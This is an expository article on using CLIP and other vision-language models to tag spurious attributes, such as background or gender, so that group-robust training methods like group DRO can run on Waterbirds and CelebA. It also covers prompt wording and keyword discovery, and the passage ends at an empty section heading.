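# Zero-shot tagging of spurious attributes with vision-language models for group-robust training

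## Spurious attributes, groups and image-text similarity

A spurious attribute is a property of an image that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a classifier can score well from the ground alone but fails on a cow in the desert.

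Several training methods reduce this reliance, but the best known need the value of the spurious attribute for every training image. Zero-shot tagging supplies those values without annotators. A vision-language model, usually CLIP, compares each image with short text descriptions of the possible values ("a forest", "the sea"), and the closest description becomes the image's tag. "Zero-shot" means that the model is used without first being trained on labelled examples of the attribute.

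### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence on the method comes from two datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. Each image is labeled waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird (all other birds), and its background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

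CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The correlation between the label and gender occurs naturally in the photographs.

A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two values make four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group counts for every split of both datasets, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses both benchmarks with the same training counts. The last column below gives the test accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier on each group, as measured in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

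| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| **All Waterbirds** | **4,795** | | **97.3%** |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
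| Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |
| **All CelebA** | **162,770** | | **95.6%** |

Waterbirds has two rare groups, which have few images because they break the usual pairing of label and attribute. CelebA has only one: men and women are nearly balanced among the non-blond faces, but only about 1 in 17 blond faces is a man's. Sagawa and colleagues could paste as many birds as they liked onto mismatched backgrounds, so the Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so each one changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

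### What ordinary training optimizes

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss on that one image. Every image has equal weight, so the waterbirds on land together carry 1.2% of the total. Average accuracy also gives this group little weight. Weighting the four Waterbirds accuracies in the table by each group's share of the training set gives an average of 97.3%. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong, but was otherwise unchanged, would still average about 96.5%.

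The field therefore reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues used empirical risk minimization (ERM) to train ResNet-50 networks until they fitted the training data. The networks averaged 97.3% test accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%. Even in the worst group, they classified at least 99.9% of the *training* images correctly. In effect, the Waterbirds network had memorized the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and learned little from them that applied to new images.

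But ERM's worst-group accuracy varies across experiments. A wider search over training settings raised it to 63.7% and 47.8%, Liu and colleagues got 72.6% and 47.2%, and a Waterbirds model that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data reached only 6.7%. Much of a large gain over ERM can therefore come from a weak ERM run.

### Reweighting and group DRO

When the group of every training image is known, the simplest remedy is reweighting, which gives examples from rare groups more weight in the loss or samples them more often. The usual weight is the inverse of the group's frequency, $n/n_g$, where $n$ is the total number of training images and $n_g$ is the number in group $g$. On Waterbirds, the weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land, 26 for a landbird on water, 4.5 for a waterbird on water and 1.4 for a landbird on land, so each group has the same total weight. Sagawa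 and colleagues got the same effect by sampling each group with equal probability, and worst-group accuracy rose to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) changes the objective itself. It computes the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

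where $g_i$ is the group of image $i$. Some invented losses make the difference concrete. Let the average loss be 0.05 on landbirds on land, 0.40 on landbirds on water, 0.70 on waterbirds on land and 0.10 on waterbirds on water. ERM's objective is then about 0.08, and halving the loss on waterbirds on land would lower it by only 0.004. With equal total weight for each group the objective is 0.31, and the same improvement lowers it by 0.09. The group DRO objective is 0.70. After the improvement it is 0.40, because landbirds on water have become the worst group, and the pressure now shifts to them.

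The group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, rescales the weights to sum to one, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the image's group. Reweighting instead uses fixed weights, set in advance from the group counts. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

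Group DRO's gain over ERM depends on keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Once every training loss is near zero, so is the largest group loss, and group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. With default settings it scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ERM. It beat ERM only with a much stronger penalty on large weights or with early stopping.

### Why group labels are scarce

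Both remedies need $g_i$ for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues had it for Waterbirds because they chose the backgrounds themselves, and CelebA's annotations include gender. But the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which tested several correction methods that rely on group labels for at least a representative part of the data, including group DRO, found that such labels rarely exist in practice.

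Labeling spurious attributes takes a lot of work. The class labels usually exist already, because training the classifier requires them, but someone has to go over every image again to label the spurious attribute. Nam and colleagues add that the annotator must understand both the target and the spurious attribute. Text can take even more work. Liu and colleagues point out that to study bias in detecting toxic comments, an annotator has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Rare groups add to the work, since an annotator who wants a hundred blond men from CelebA has to look through roughly 1,750 blond faces.

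Before anyone used text to infer groups, researchers did so in three main ways. JTT (Just Train Twice), by Liu and colleagues, briefly trains an ERM model, treats the training images it gets wrong as likely members of rare groups, and trains a second model with those images counted several times. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) clusters an ERM model's internal features within each class and uses the clusters as groups for group DRO. SSA, by Nam and colleagues, trains an attribute predictor on a small group-labelled set and the remaining unlabelled images. On CelebA, the labelled set was as small as 993 of the 182,637 training and validation images.

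The trouble with an ERM model's mistakes is that they have more than one cause. JTT's list of mistakes on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the list. That works out at 49 images in a list of about 257. More than half of the list was waterbirds on water, where the background *agrees* with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model gets these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are a minority of the training set. On CelebA the list held 94.7% of the blond men, at a purity of 9.4%. (Purity is the share of images assigned to a group that truly belong to it; recall is the share of the group's true members that the assignment catches.)

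JTT still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, so a list this impure is useful for training. Even the waterbirds on water helped, since removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy by six percentage points. However, the list only identifies hard images and doesn't show which background each one has.

Clustering had a similar limit. The best-matching cluster for blond men had a recall of 88% but a purity of only 14%, and group DRO on the clusters reached only 53.7% accuracy on CelebA's worst group. Sohoni and colleagues then replaced the ERM model's features with those of BiT, an image model pretrained on a very large general collection. This raised purity for blond men to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, though recall fell to 68%. A network trained on a wide range of images separates men from women much more cleanly than one trained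 only to detect blond hair, which retains only rough information about gender. BiT's features did not help on their other datasets, including Waterbirds. Clusters are also unlabeled, so someone still has to look at the images in each one to learn what they have in common.

### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP keeps the broad pretraining and lets the user name the attribute in words. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million captioned images to predict which caption goes with which image. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

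Tagging needs no further training. The user writes one prompt for each value of the attribute, and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector $v_a$, where $a$ stands for the value. The image encoder turns the image $x$ into a vector $u$. The score of the image against each prompt is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s_a = \frac{u \cdot v_a}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_a\rVert}$$

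It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, then turn the scores into tag probabilities with a softmax:

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_a/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{s_{a'}/T}}$$

The sum runs over all the prompts, so the probabilities add to one. The temperature $T$ matters a great deal because the similarities of competing prompts are often close. CLIP learned its own temperature during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/T$ at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) accordingly writes CLIP's score as 100 times the cosine similarity, which means $T = 0.01$.

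Take a photograph of a waterbird whose similarity is 0.24 to the land prompt and 0.22 to the water prompt. Dividing by 0.01 gives 24 and 22. The probability of land is

$$\frac{e^{24}}{e^{24}+e^{22}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

and the probability of water is 0.12. The tag is land.

With two prompts and a fixed temperature $T$, the probability depends only on the margin, which is the similarity to one prompt minus the similarity to the other. Similarities of 0.34 and 0.32 would give the same 0.88. A margin of 0.05 would give more than 0.99, and a margin of zero would give 0.5. Raising $T$ to 0.1 does not change the tag but lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.55, so the probability reflects the choice of $T$ as much as the image. Treating it as the chance that the background is land is an interpretation that needs checking against images with known backgrounds.

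The softmax also cannot return "neither", so a bird against an empty sky still gets probabilities for land and water that sum to one. The opposite case, a background with both land and water, occurs in Waterbirds, as Ghosal and Li show.

### From tag to group

The photograph's tag, land, and its class label, waterbird, together give it the pseudo group label used in training, waterbird on land. The tagger never has to distinguish between kinds of bird. If the class labels are right, a wrong tag can only move an image to the other group in its class, so a waterbird on water may be grouped with the waterbirds on land but never with the landbirds. This gives some protection, but not much for the 56 waterbirds on land, because any of the 1,057 waterbirds on water could still be mistagged into their group. Ghosal and Li split the photograph between the two groups instead of choosing one, counting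 it as 0.88 of a waterbird on land and 0.12 of a waterbird on water.

Once training is over the tags have done their work. The finished classifier gets the image alone, with no tag and no group.

Ghosal and Li wrote that no earlier work had explored CLIP for pseudo group labelling. In an appendix, they offered it as an alternative to a predictor trained on group-labelled images. Tagging took 0.2 hours on Waterbirds and 0.6 on CelebA, compared with 7.3 and 5.2 hours for SSA's semi-supervised predictor. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) also infers groups from attribute prompts when annotations are missing, but uses them to correct the vision-language model's own zero-shot predictions rather than for training.

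## Deciding whether a model can read the attribute

CLIP seems an odd choice for sorting training images into groups, because it makes the kind of mistake that its tags are supposed to help correct. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports the zero-shot accuracy of two CLIP models at telling waterbirds from landbirds. The larger model, ViT-L/14@336px, correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land but only 34.0% of waterbirds on land. The smaller model, a ResNet-50, did worst on landbirds on water, with 44.9% accuracy.

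As a tagger, though, CLIP only has to identify the background, not the bird. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured how well CLIP does each task.

### Label accuracy and attribute accuracy

They used CLIP ViT-L/14 and the usual four groups in every row. The label prompts were phrases such as "This is the image of a waterbird," and the background prompts were "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest." They also tried telling the model to ignore the attribute, and asking for the label and attribute together ("a waterbird in front of forest").

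| What the prompts ask for | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 59.38% | 91.97% | 77.69% | 81.11% |
| Label, ignoring the attribute | 61.37% | 92.58% | 86.73% | 90.28% |
| Label and attribute together | 57.38% | 88.15% | 78.54% | 83.11% |
| Attribute | 90.55% | 96.33% | 95.01% | 99.15% |

On Waterbirds, the same model was 31 points better in its worst group at naming the background than at naming the bird. (For CelebA, Setlur and colleagues describe gender as the label and hair color as the spurious attribute, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The numbers fit the usual one, since CLIP finds gender much easier than blond hair.)

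The instruction to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy by only two points on Waterbirds, and asking for both at once lowered it by two. On CelebA, however, the instruction raised it by nine points. It is hard to conclude much from this, because CLIP cannot follow instructions and the extra words just move the prompt's vector. With Llama-2, a language model that does take them, the instruction lowered worst-group accuracy from 59.3% to 52.8% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not.

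Naming the background in the label prompt might do little. Suppose the vector for "a waterbird in front of forest" were the sum of a waterbird vector and a forest vector, and the landbird prompt worked the same way. The forest vector would then add the same amount to both scores, so the choice between waterbird and landbird would not change. Naming the background can help only to the extent that the vector for the combined phrase differs from this sum.

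*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu et al., 2023) tested a more careful version, in which CLIP first estimates the background and then classifies the bird given that estimate. With only "on land" and "on water" as backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.3% to 66.1% for ViT-B/32, fell from 26.8% to 16.1% for ViT-B/16, and stayed at about 45% for ViT-L/14. A longer list of backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy by 13 to 20 points for all four models tested, with some loss of average accuracy. So the claim that describing the attribute does not help is too strong, though all of these results are well below the 90.55% for the background alone.

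The size of the gap depends on the set-up. For a ViT-L/14 with plain label prompts, Setlur and colleagues got 59.4% in the worst group, while An and colleagues got 44.6%. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for OpenAI's CLIP on waterbirds on land, more than twice the 34.0% above. The 31-point gap is therefore one measurement, and other prompts could give a much larger or smaller one.

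A worst-group tagging accuracy of 90.55% can still put many errors in a small group. If the worst group were waterbirds on water, and the training images were as hard to tag as the test images, about 100 of them would be mistagged as waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 true members. Even so, a classifier trained on the tags came within about two points of one trained on the true groups.

### Why the easier feature wins

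Setlur and colleagues explain the gap with a small mathematical model. Each image has a label $y$, which is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and a background $a$, which is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The two agree with probability $p$. The image itself is a list of numbers. One reflects the bird, one reflects the background, and the rest are noise that has nothing to do with either:

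$$x_{\text{bird}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_{\text{back}} = a$$

The bird feature is correct on average but noisy, with spread $\sigma$, and the background feature is exact. This setup assumes that the background is easier to see.

Pretraining uses four captions, one for each kind of bird and one for each background. The caption "waterbird" goes with random images of waterbirds, and "water" goes with random images that contain water. If $p = 0.95$, as in the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the images under either caption show a waterbird on water. Contrastive training places a caption near its images, so two captions with almost the same images end up with almost the same vector.

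The other half of the argument concerns the image encoder, and ordinary least squares is enough to show the idea. Take $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 1$ and look for the best linear prediction of the label from the two features. It is

$$\hat{y} = 0.16\,x_{\text{bird}} + 0.76\,x_{\text{back}}$$

The background gets nearly five times the weight of the bird because it matches the label 95% of the time and has no blur. For a typical waterbird on land, $x_{\text{bird}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{back}} = -1$, so the prediction is $-0.60$, a landbird. The best linear prediction of the *background* is $x_{\text{back}}$ alone, which is always right. With a clearer view of the bird, say $\sigma = 0.3$, the weights for predicting the label become 0.68 on the bird and 0.29 on the background, and the typical waterbird on land is classified correctly. The failure thus needs both a strong correlation and a label that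 is harder to see than the attribute.

Setlur and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 works out what contrastive pretraining learns in this setting when both encoders are linear and produce vectors of length two. The loss they analyze rewards similarity between matching images and captions and penalizes large similarities between random pairs:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\!\left[\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[\left(\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right)^2\right]$$

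where $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\omega$ the text encoder and $t$ a caption. In their solution, "waterbird" and "water" both get the text vector $(1, 1)$, and "landbird" and "land" both get $(1, -1)$. The first coordinate is the same everywhere, so only the second can decide between two prompts. For an image, that second coordinate is

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\;x_{\text{bird}} + \cos\alpha\;x_{\text{back}}$$

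with an angle $\alpha$ that shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma^2$ or faster. The blurrier the bird, the closer the score comes to the background alone.

Theorem 4.1 turns this into error rates. With unlimited pretraining data, and a $\sigma$ that is not too small, the errors on the worst group are

$$\text{label: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}(-c_1\,p\,\sigma), \qquad \text{attribute: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}(c_2\,p\,\sigma)$$

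where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The function $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{erfc}$ equals one half at zero, approaches 1 on the negative side and approaches 0 on the positive side. The label predictor is therefore wrong more than half the time on its worst group, which is worse than guessing, while the attribute predictor makes few errors in any group. A stronger correlation makes the first worse and the second better. More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes an infinite amount.

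### How far the theory fits real CLIP

The assumptions are restrictive. Real encoders are deep networks that output vectors with hundreds of dimensions, real captions vary widely, and CLIP's loss is a softmax over the pairs in a batch. The most important assumption is that the pretraining data has the same correlation as the downstream task. Nobody has shown this for Waterbirds, whose creators chose to match bird type and background in 95% of the training images.

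In the proof, the label prompts and the attribute prompts get the same vectors, so the two predictors are the same function. For an image of a waterbird on land, exactly one of the two predictions would then be right. Setlur and colleagues' own measurements rule this out. In every group, CLIP got the label right on at least 59.38% of the images and the background right on at least 90.55%, so it got both right on at least 49.9%. The text vectors of real CLIP therefore separate "waterbird" from "water" at least partly.

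Bird and background are also at least partly separable in image features. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) identified the ten components of each model that were most associated with location but not with the bird class, and replaced their outputs with their average over the dataset. Both worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds rose for every model. If bird and background were inseparable, removing the background information would have damaged the bird information. Setlur and colleagues' result with true groups also supports separability, since a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features reached 93.23% accuracy in its worst group. The features therefore contain information about the bird that the label prompts use poorly.

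"Worse than guessing" describes only some of the measurements (34.0% and 44.6%, but not 59.4% or 70.1%). Background only partly explains even the low ones. ViT-L/14@336px classified only 55.6% of waterbirds on *water* correctly, so it chose "landbird" too often whatever the scene, and its accuracy was another 22 points lower for waterbirds on land. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) notes that a drop in accuracy can reflect both reliance on the background and confusion between similar classes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found an example in CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. For some CLIP models, isolating the animal from its background left the accuracy gap almost unchanged, at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another.

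The weaker claim that the least-squares example illustrates still holds. Models rely on the background to predict the label because the background is easier to see, but they don't need the bird to predict the background. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compared how well different patches of an image match the text. On Waterbirds, the background patches scored higher than the bird in all four groups. On CelebA, where the spurious attribute is part of the face, the object scored higher than the background.

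Indirect evidence also suggests that CLIP inherits such correlations from its training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labeled the perceived gender of people in a public collection of 400 million captioned images and counted how often each gender appeared alongside particular categories in the captions. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on the collection. The evidence is indirect because it covers only gender and OpenAI trained CLIP on a different dataset.

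### Larger models and better data

Setlur and colleagues also looked at the effect of model size. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrowed for the background but stayed the same or widened for the bird. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the first two are the same size and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image. The pattern is better supported in text, where they compared eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

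Other studies found that scale helps. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to identify the spurious features that CLIP models learn. They argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective adds no robustness of its own, but they found that larger models and better data reduced reliance on spurious features. In *From What to How* (2025), larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating true images of a class from misleading ones.

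The largest comparison so far, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measured overall accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars consists of composite images labelled by type of car, urban or country. Its two spurious attributes are the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The label and both attributes have two values each, which makes eight groups.

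The table gives the rank correlation of each result with the number of parameters and with the amount of training data. A value of 1 means the larger model (or dataset) always does better, and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the network changed. On ImageNet, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on average and did better in 25 of the 26 comparisons. On CelebA it scored 0.6 points lower on average, so the positive correlation in the table is probably due more to these other differences than to size. On UrbanCars it scored 4.2 points lower on average, but individual results varied widely.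 One family went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as model size increased.

Sarridis and colleagues report that data quality has a strong effect. Models trained on one curated dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on a largely unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole difference to curation, which goes too far because the two averages also cover different architectures. But the broad conclusion fits earlier work. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced CLIP's robustness to other kinds of shift mainly to the choice of training data. It ruled out the size of the training set as the cause, so the two studies disagree about the effect of size.

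For label prediction, Setlur and colleagues' finding holds up well on data with two spurious attributes and less clearly on data with one. The 2026 study leaves the question open for tagging, because it never tested whether any model could identify the background, the added object or the person's gender. A model's worst-group accuracy on the label is a poor guide to its value as a tagger. In the least-squares example, the label predictor failed because the background was so easy to read.

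### Conditions for use

Someone has to name the attribute, a step that claims of "annotation-free" methods tend to obscure. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that remove spurious attributes from the features of a frozen model. Of the five earlier methods it lists, four need the attribute in words. The user supplies it for one, and a language model guesses it from the class names for the other three.

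A language model's guess about which attributes are spurious can be wrong. On UrbanCars, it can infer that city cars tend to appear on city streets, but it has no basis for guessing the added object, which is there only because the dataset's makers pasted it in. With guessed attributes, the PRISM method reached a worst-group accuracy of 3.2%, compared with 38.7% for a plain linear classifier on the unmodified features. When Mertia and colleagues gave PRISM the two correct attributes, its accuracy rose to 17.7%, still well below that of the linear classifier.

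The second part of that failure should matter less for tagging. PRISM deletes directions from the image features and can remove some class information along with the attribute, whereas tagging leaves the features unchanged. But the text directions for the two attributes had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so tags from background prompts may also depend on the object. And if nobody names the object, the tags will divide the images by background only, and groups that differ in the object will stay mixed. Searching captions for candidate names can help. Mertia and colleagues' own method needs no names because it looks for very similar images with different labels, but it produces corrected features, not attribute tags.

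The attribute also has to be visible in the image the tagger gets. Girrbach and colleagues found that the accuracy of automatic labels of perceived gender, measured against human labels, fell below 90% when a side of the box around a person was shorter than 30 pixels. When most of the person was hidden, their classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing even though human annotators had chosen "unclear". CelebA's close-up portraits avoid both problems, so the 95% in its worst group is a favorable case. If the attribute is faint compared with the label, the least-squares argument applies in reverse. The tagger can recognize the class and infer the attribute that usually goes with it, and it will then be wrong mostly in the rare groups.

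Zero-shot tagging requires words that separate the attribute's values. An and colleagues altered half of the images in ImageNet in one of 13 ways and had CLIP pick out the altered ones, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy averaged 74%, but it was 89–94% for added fog and only 57–59% for a change in brightness. Most people have a clear idea of what "foggy" looks like, while "bright" has no fixed boundary. Other words have too many meanings. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, and it is among the more than 220 failures that *From What to How* found in CLIP. For some attributes, people disagree about the values, and no prompt will separate them cleanly. When Girrbach and colleagues checked labels of perceived race and ethnicity, two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier (0.654 against 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 1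 is perfect agreement).

Finally, the tagger's training data must have covered images of the kind being tagged. With a simple prompt, An and colleagues' CLIP model correctly identified 88% of images on a test with 37 breeds of cats and dogs. On satellite images with only ten types of land use, its accuracy was 51%, which rose to 59% with prompts that described the images better. These are class accuracies, but tagging an attribute of a satellite image relies on the same encoder. To tag chest X-rays, Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI, instead of CLIP, and gave it a long description of the drainage tube to look for.

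## Writing the prompts

People who tag with CLIP have worded the same attribute in different ways. For Waterbirds, Setlur and colleagues named a bird and then the scene. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did the same in a longer phrase. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) left the bird out, and An and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each kind of bird on each background.

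| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | "Bird in front of water" | "Bird in front of a forest" |
| Jiang and colleagues | "a photo of a bird on water" | "a photo of a bird in a forest" |
| Lu and colleagues | "a photo with a water background" | "a photo with a land background" |
| An and colleagues | "a photo of a waterbird, on water" and "a photo of a landbird, on water" | the same two with "on land" |

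For CelebA, Lu and colleagues used only the bare words "female" and "male".

Prompt wording may matter a lot. With a ViT-L/14, Setlur and colleagues tagged 90.55% of the worst group correctly and Jiang and colleagues 72.0%, but their experiments may differ in more than the prompts. Two studies made controlled comparisons, but neither isolates the effect of wording on background tags. An and colleagues measured attribute accuracy on artificially altered ImageNet pictures. Lu and colleagues varied the prompts on Waterbirds, but they report how often CLIP then named the bird correctly, rather than the background.

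### Names for the values

To read those results, one has to know what Lu and colleagues' method, TIE*, does with a tag. It trains nothing and only corrects CLIP's zero-shot predictions. CLIP tags each image with the closest attribute prompt, and TIE* then subtracts a multiple of that prompt's text vector from the image vector:

$$u' = u - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \text{the average of } u \cdot v_a \text{ over the images tagged } a$$

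Here $v_a$ has length one. CLIP compares the shifted vector $u'$ with the label prompts as usual. The attribute prompt therefore determines both the tag and the direction of the shift. TIE, the version without the asterisk, uses the true attribute values instead of the tags.

Lu and colleagues tried names for the background at three levels of generality, taken from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The general names were "fluid" and "ground", and the plain names were "water" and "land". They also used five specific names for each background, such as "sea" and "creek" for water or "farmland" and "desert" for land, and averaged their text vectors. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of TIE* at naming the bird, with a ViT-L/14.

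| Template | General names | Plain names | Five specific names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo with …" | 53.97% | 61.60% | 65.26% |
| "A photo with a spurious feature, …" | 46.48% | 63.77% | 63.19% |
| The name alone | 45.90% | 60.62% | 59.56% |

(The paper labels the 63.19% row as a second result for the name alone, evidently a misprint.)

Scores fell by 8 to 17 points with general names, unsurprisingly, since few people would caption a picture of the sea "fluid". Specific names raised scores with one template but lowered them slightly with the other two. One reason may be that the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all forest, so "farmland" and "desert" don't describe any of them. Two of the four pairs of prompts above use "forest", which does fit.

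### Names from the classifier's mistakes

Someone who did not build the dataset may not know that "land" means forest. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo et al., 2023) uses a method called Bias-to-Text to get the names from the images.

It starts from an ordinarily trained classifier and a validation set that has class labels but no attribute labels. For each class, a captioning model describes the images that the classifier gets wrong. A keyword extractor called YAKE then pulls up to 20 words or short phrases out of the captions. Many of them merely describe the subject ("bird", "species"), so Kim and colleagues give each keyword $k$ a CLIP score:

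$$s(k) = \text{sim}(k, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(k, D_{\text{correct}})$$

The function sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and a set of images. $D_{\text{wrong}}$ holds the misclassified images of the class and $D_{\text{correct}}$ the rest. A word that fits both sets equally well scores about zero, and a word that fits the mistakes better scores above zero. (The published scores must include a multiplier, probably 100, because two average cosines cannot differ by more than 2.)

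Some of the results follow, with the classifier's accuracy on the images that go with each keyword.

| Class and its overall accuracy | Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, 75.6% | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| | branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
| | species | −0.05 | 74.2% |
| Landbird, 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| | surfer | 2.73 | 55.6% |
| | water | 1.38 | 75.0% |
| Blond, 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
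| | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |

In another list for waterbirds, "bamboo forest" (3.61) and "bamboo" (2.85) rank highest. These terms are more specific than the dataset's own annotation, which is only "land".

Kim and colleagues use keywords that score above 1.0 as names for the attribute values. A person still has to check the keywords, because "surfer" passes the cutoff even though it names something often seen near water rather than a background, and "player" fails even though the classifier does worse on those images than on "man". The cutoff also doesn't carry over to other scoring models. With BLIP-2, another vision-language model, "man" scores 4.04, "player" scores 2.67 and even "face" scores 1.46. The ranking varies much less than the scores do. All four scoring models put "man" and "bamboo forest" first in their classes, and five captioning models all produced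 "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach".

The method needs little computing. Captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation images took about half an hour on one graphics card, and the remaining steps took under a minute. But the method depends on the captioning model's ability to describe the kind of image in the dataset. When captioning chest X-rays, for example, the model produced the phrase "broken nose".

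Because the keywords come from misclassified images, they describe the attribute value that is unusual for each class. On Waterbirds this covers both values, since misclassified waterbirds yield keywords for land and misclassified landbirds yield keywords for water. On CelebA the blond class yields "man", but no keyword for the non-blond class reaches 0.6, so there is no keyword for women. This is consistent with the prompts Kim and colleagues wrote, which used "man" and "male" for one value and an empty string for the other.

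### Several names for one value

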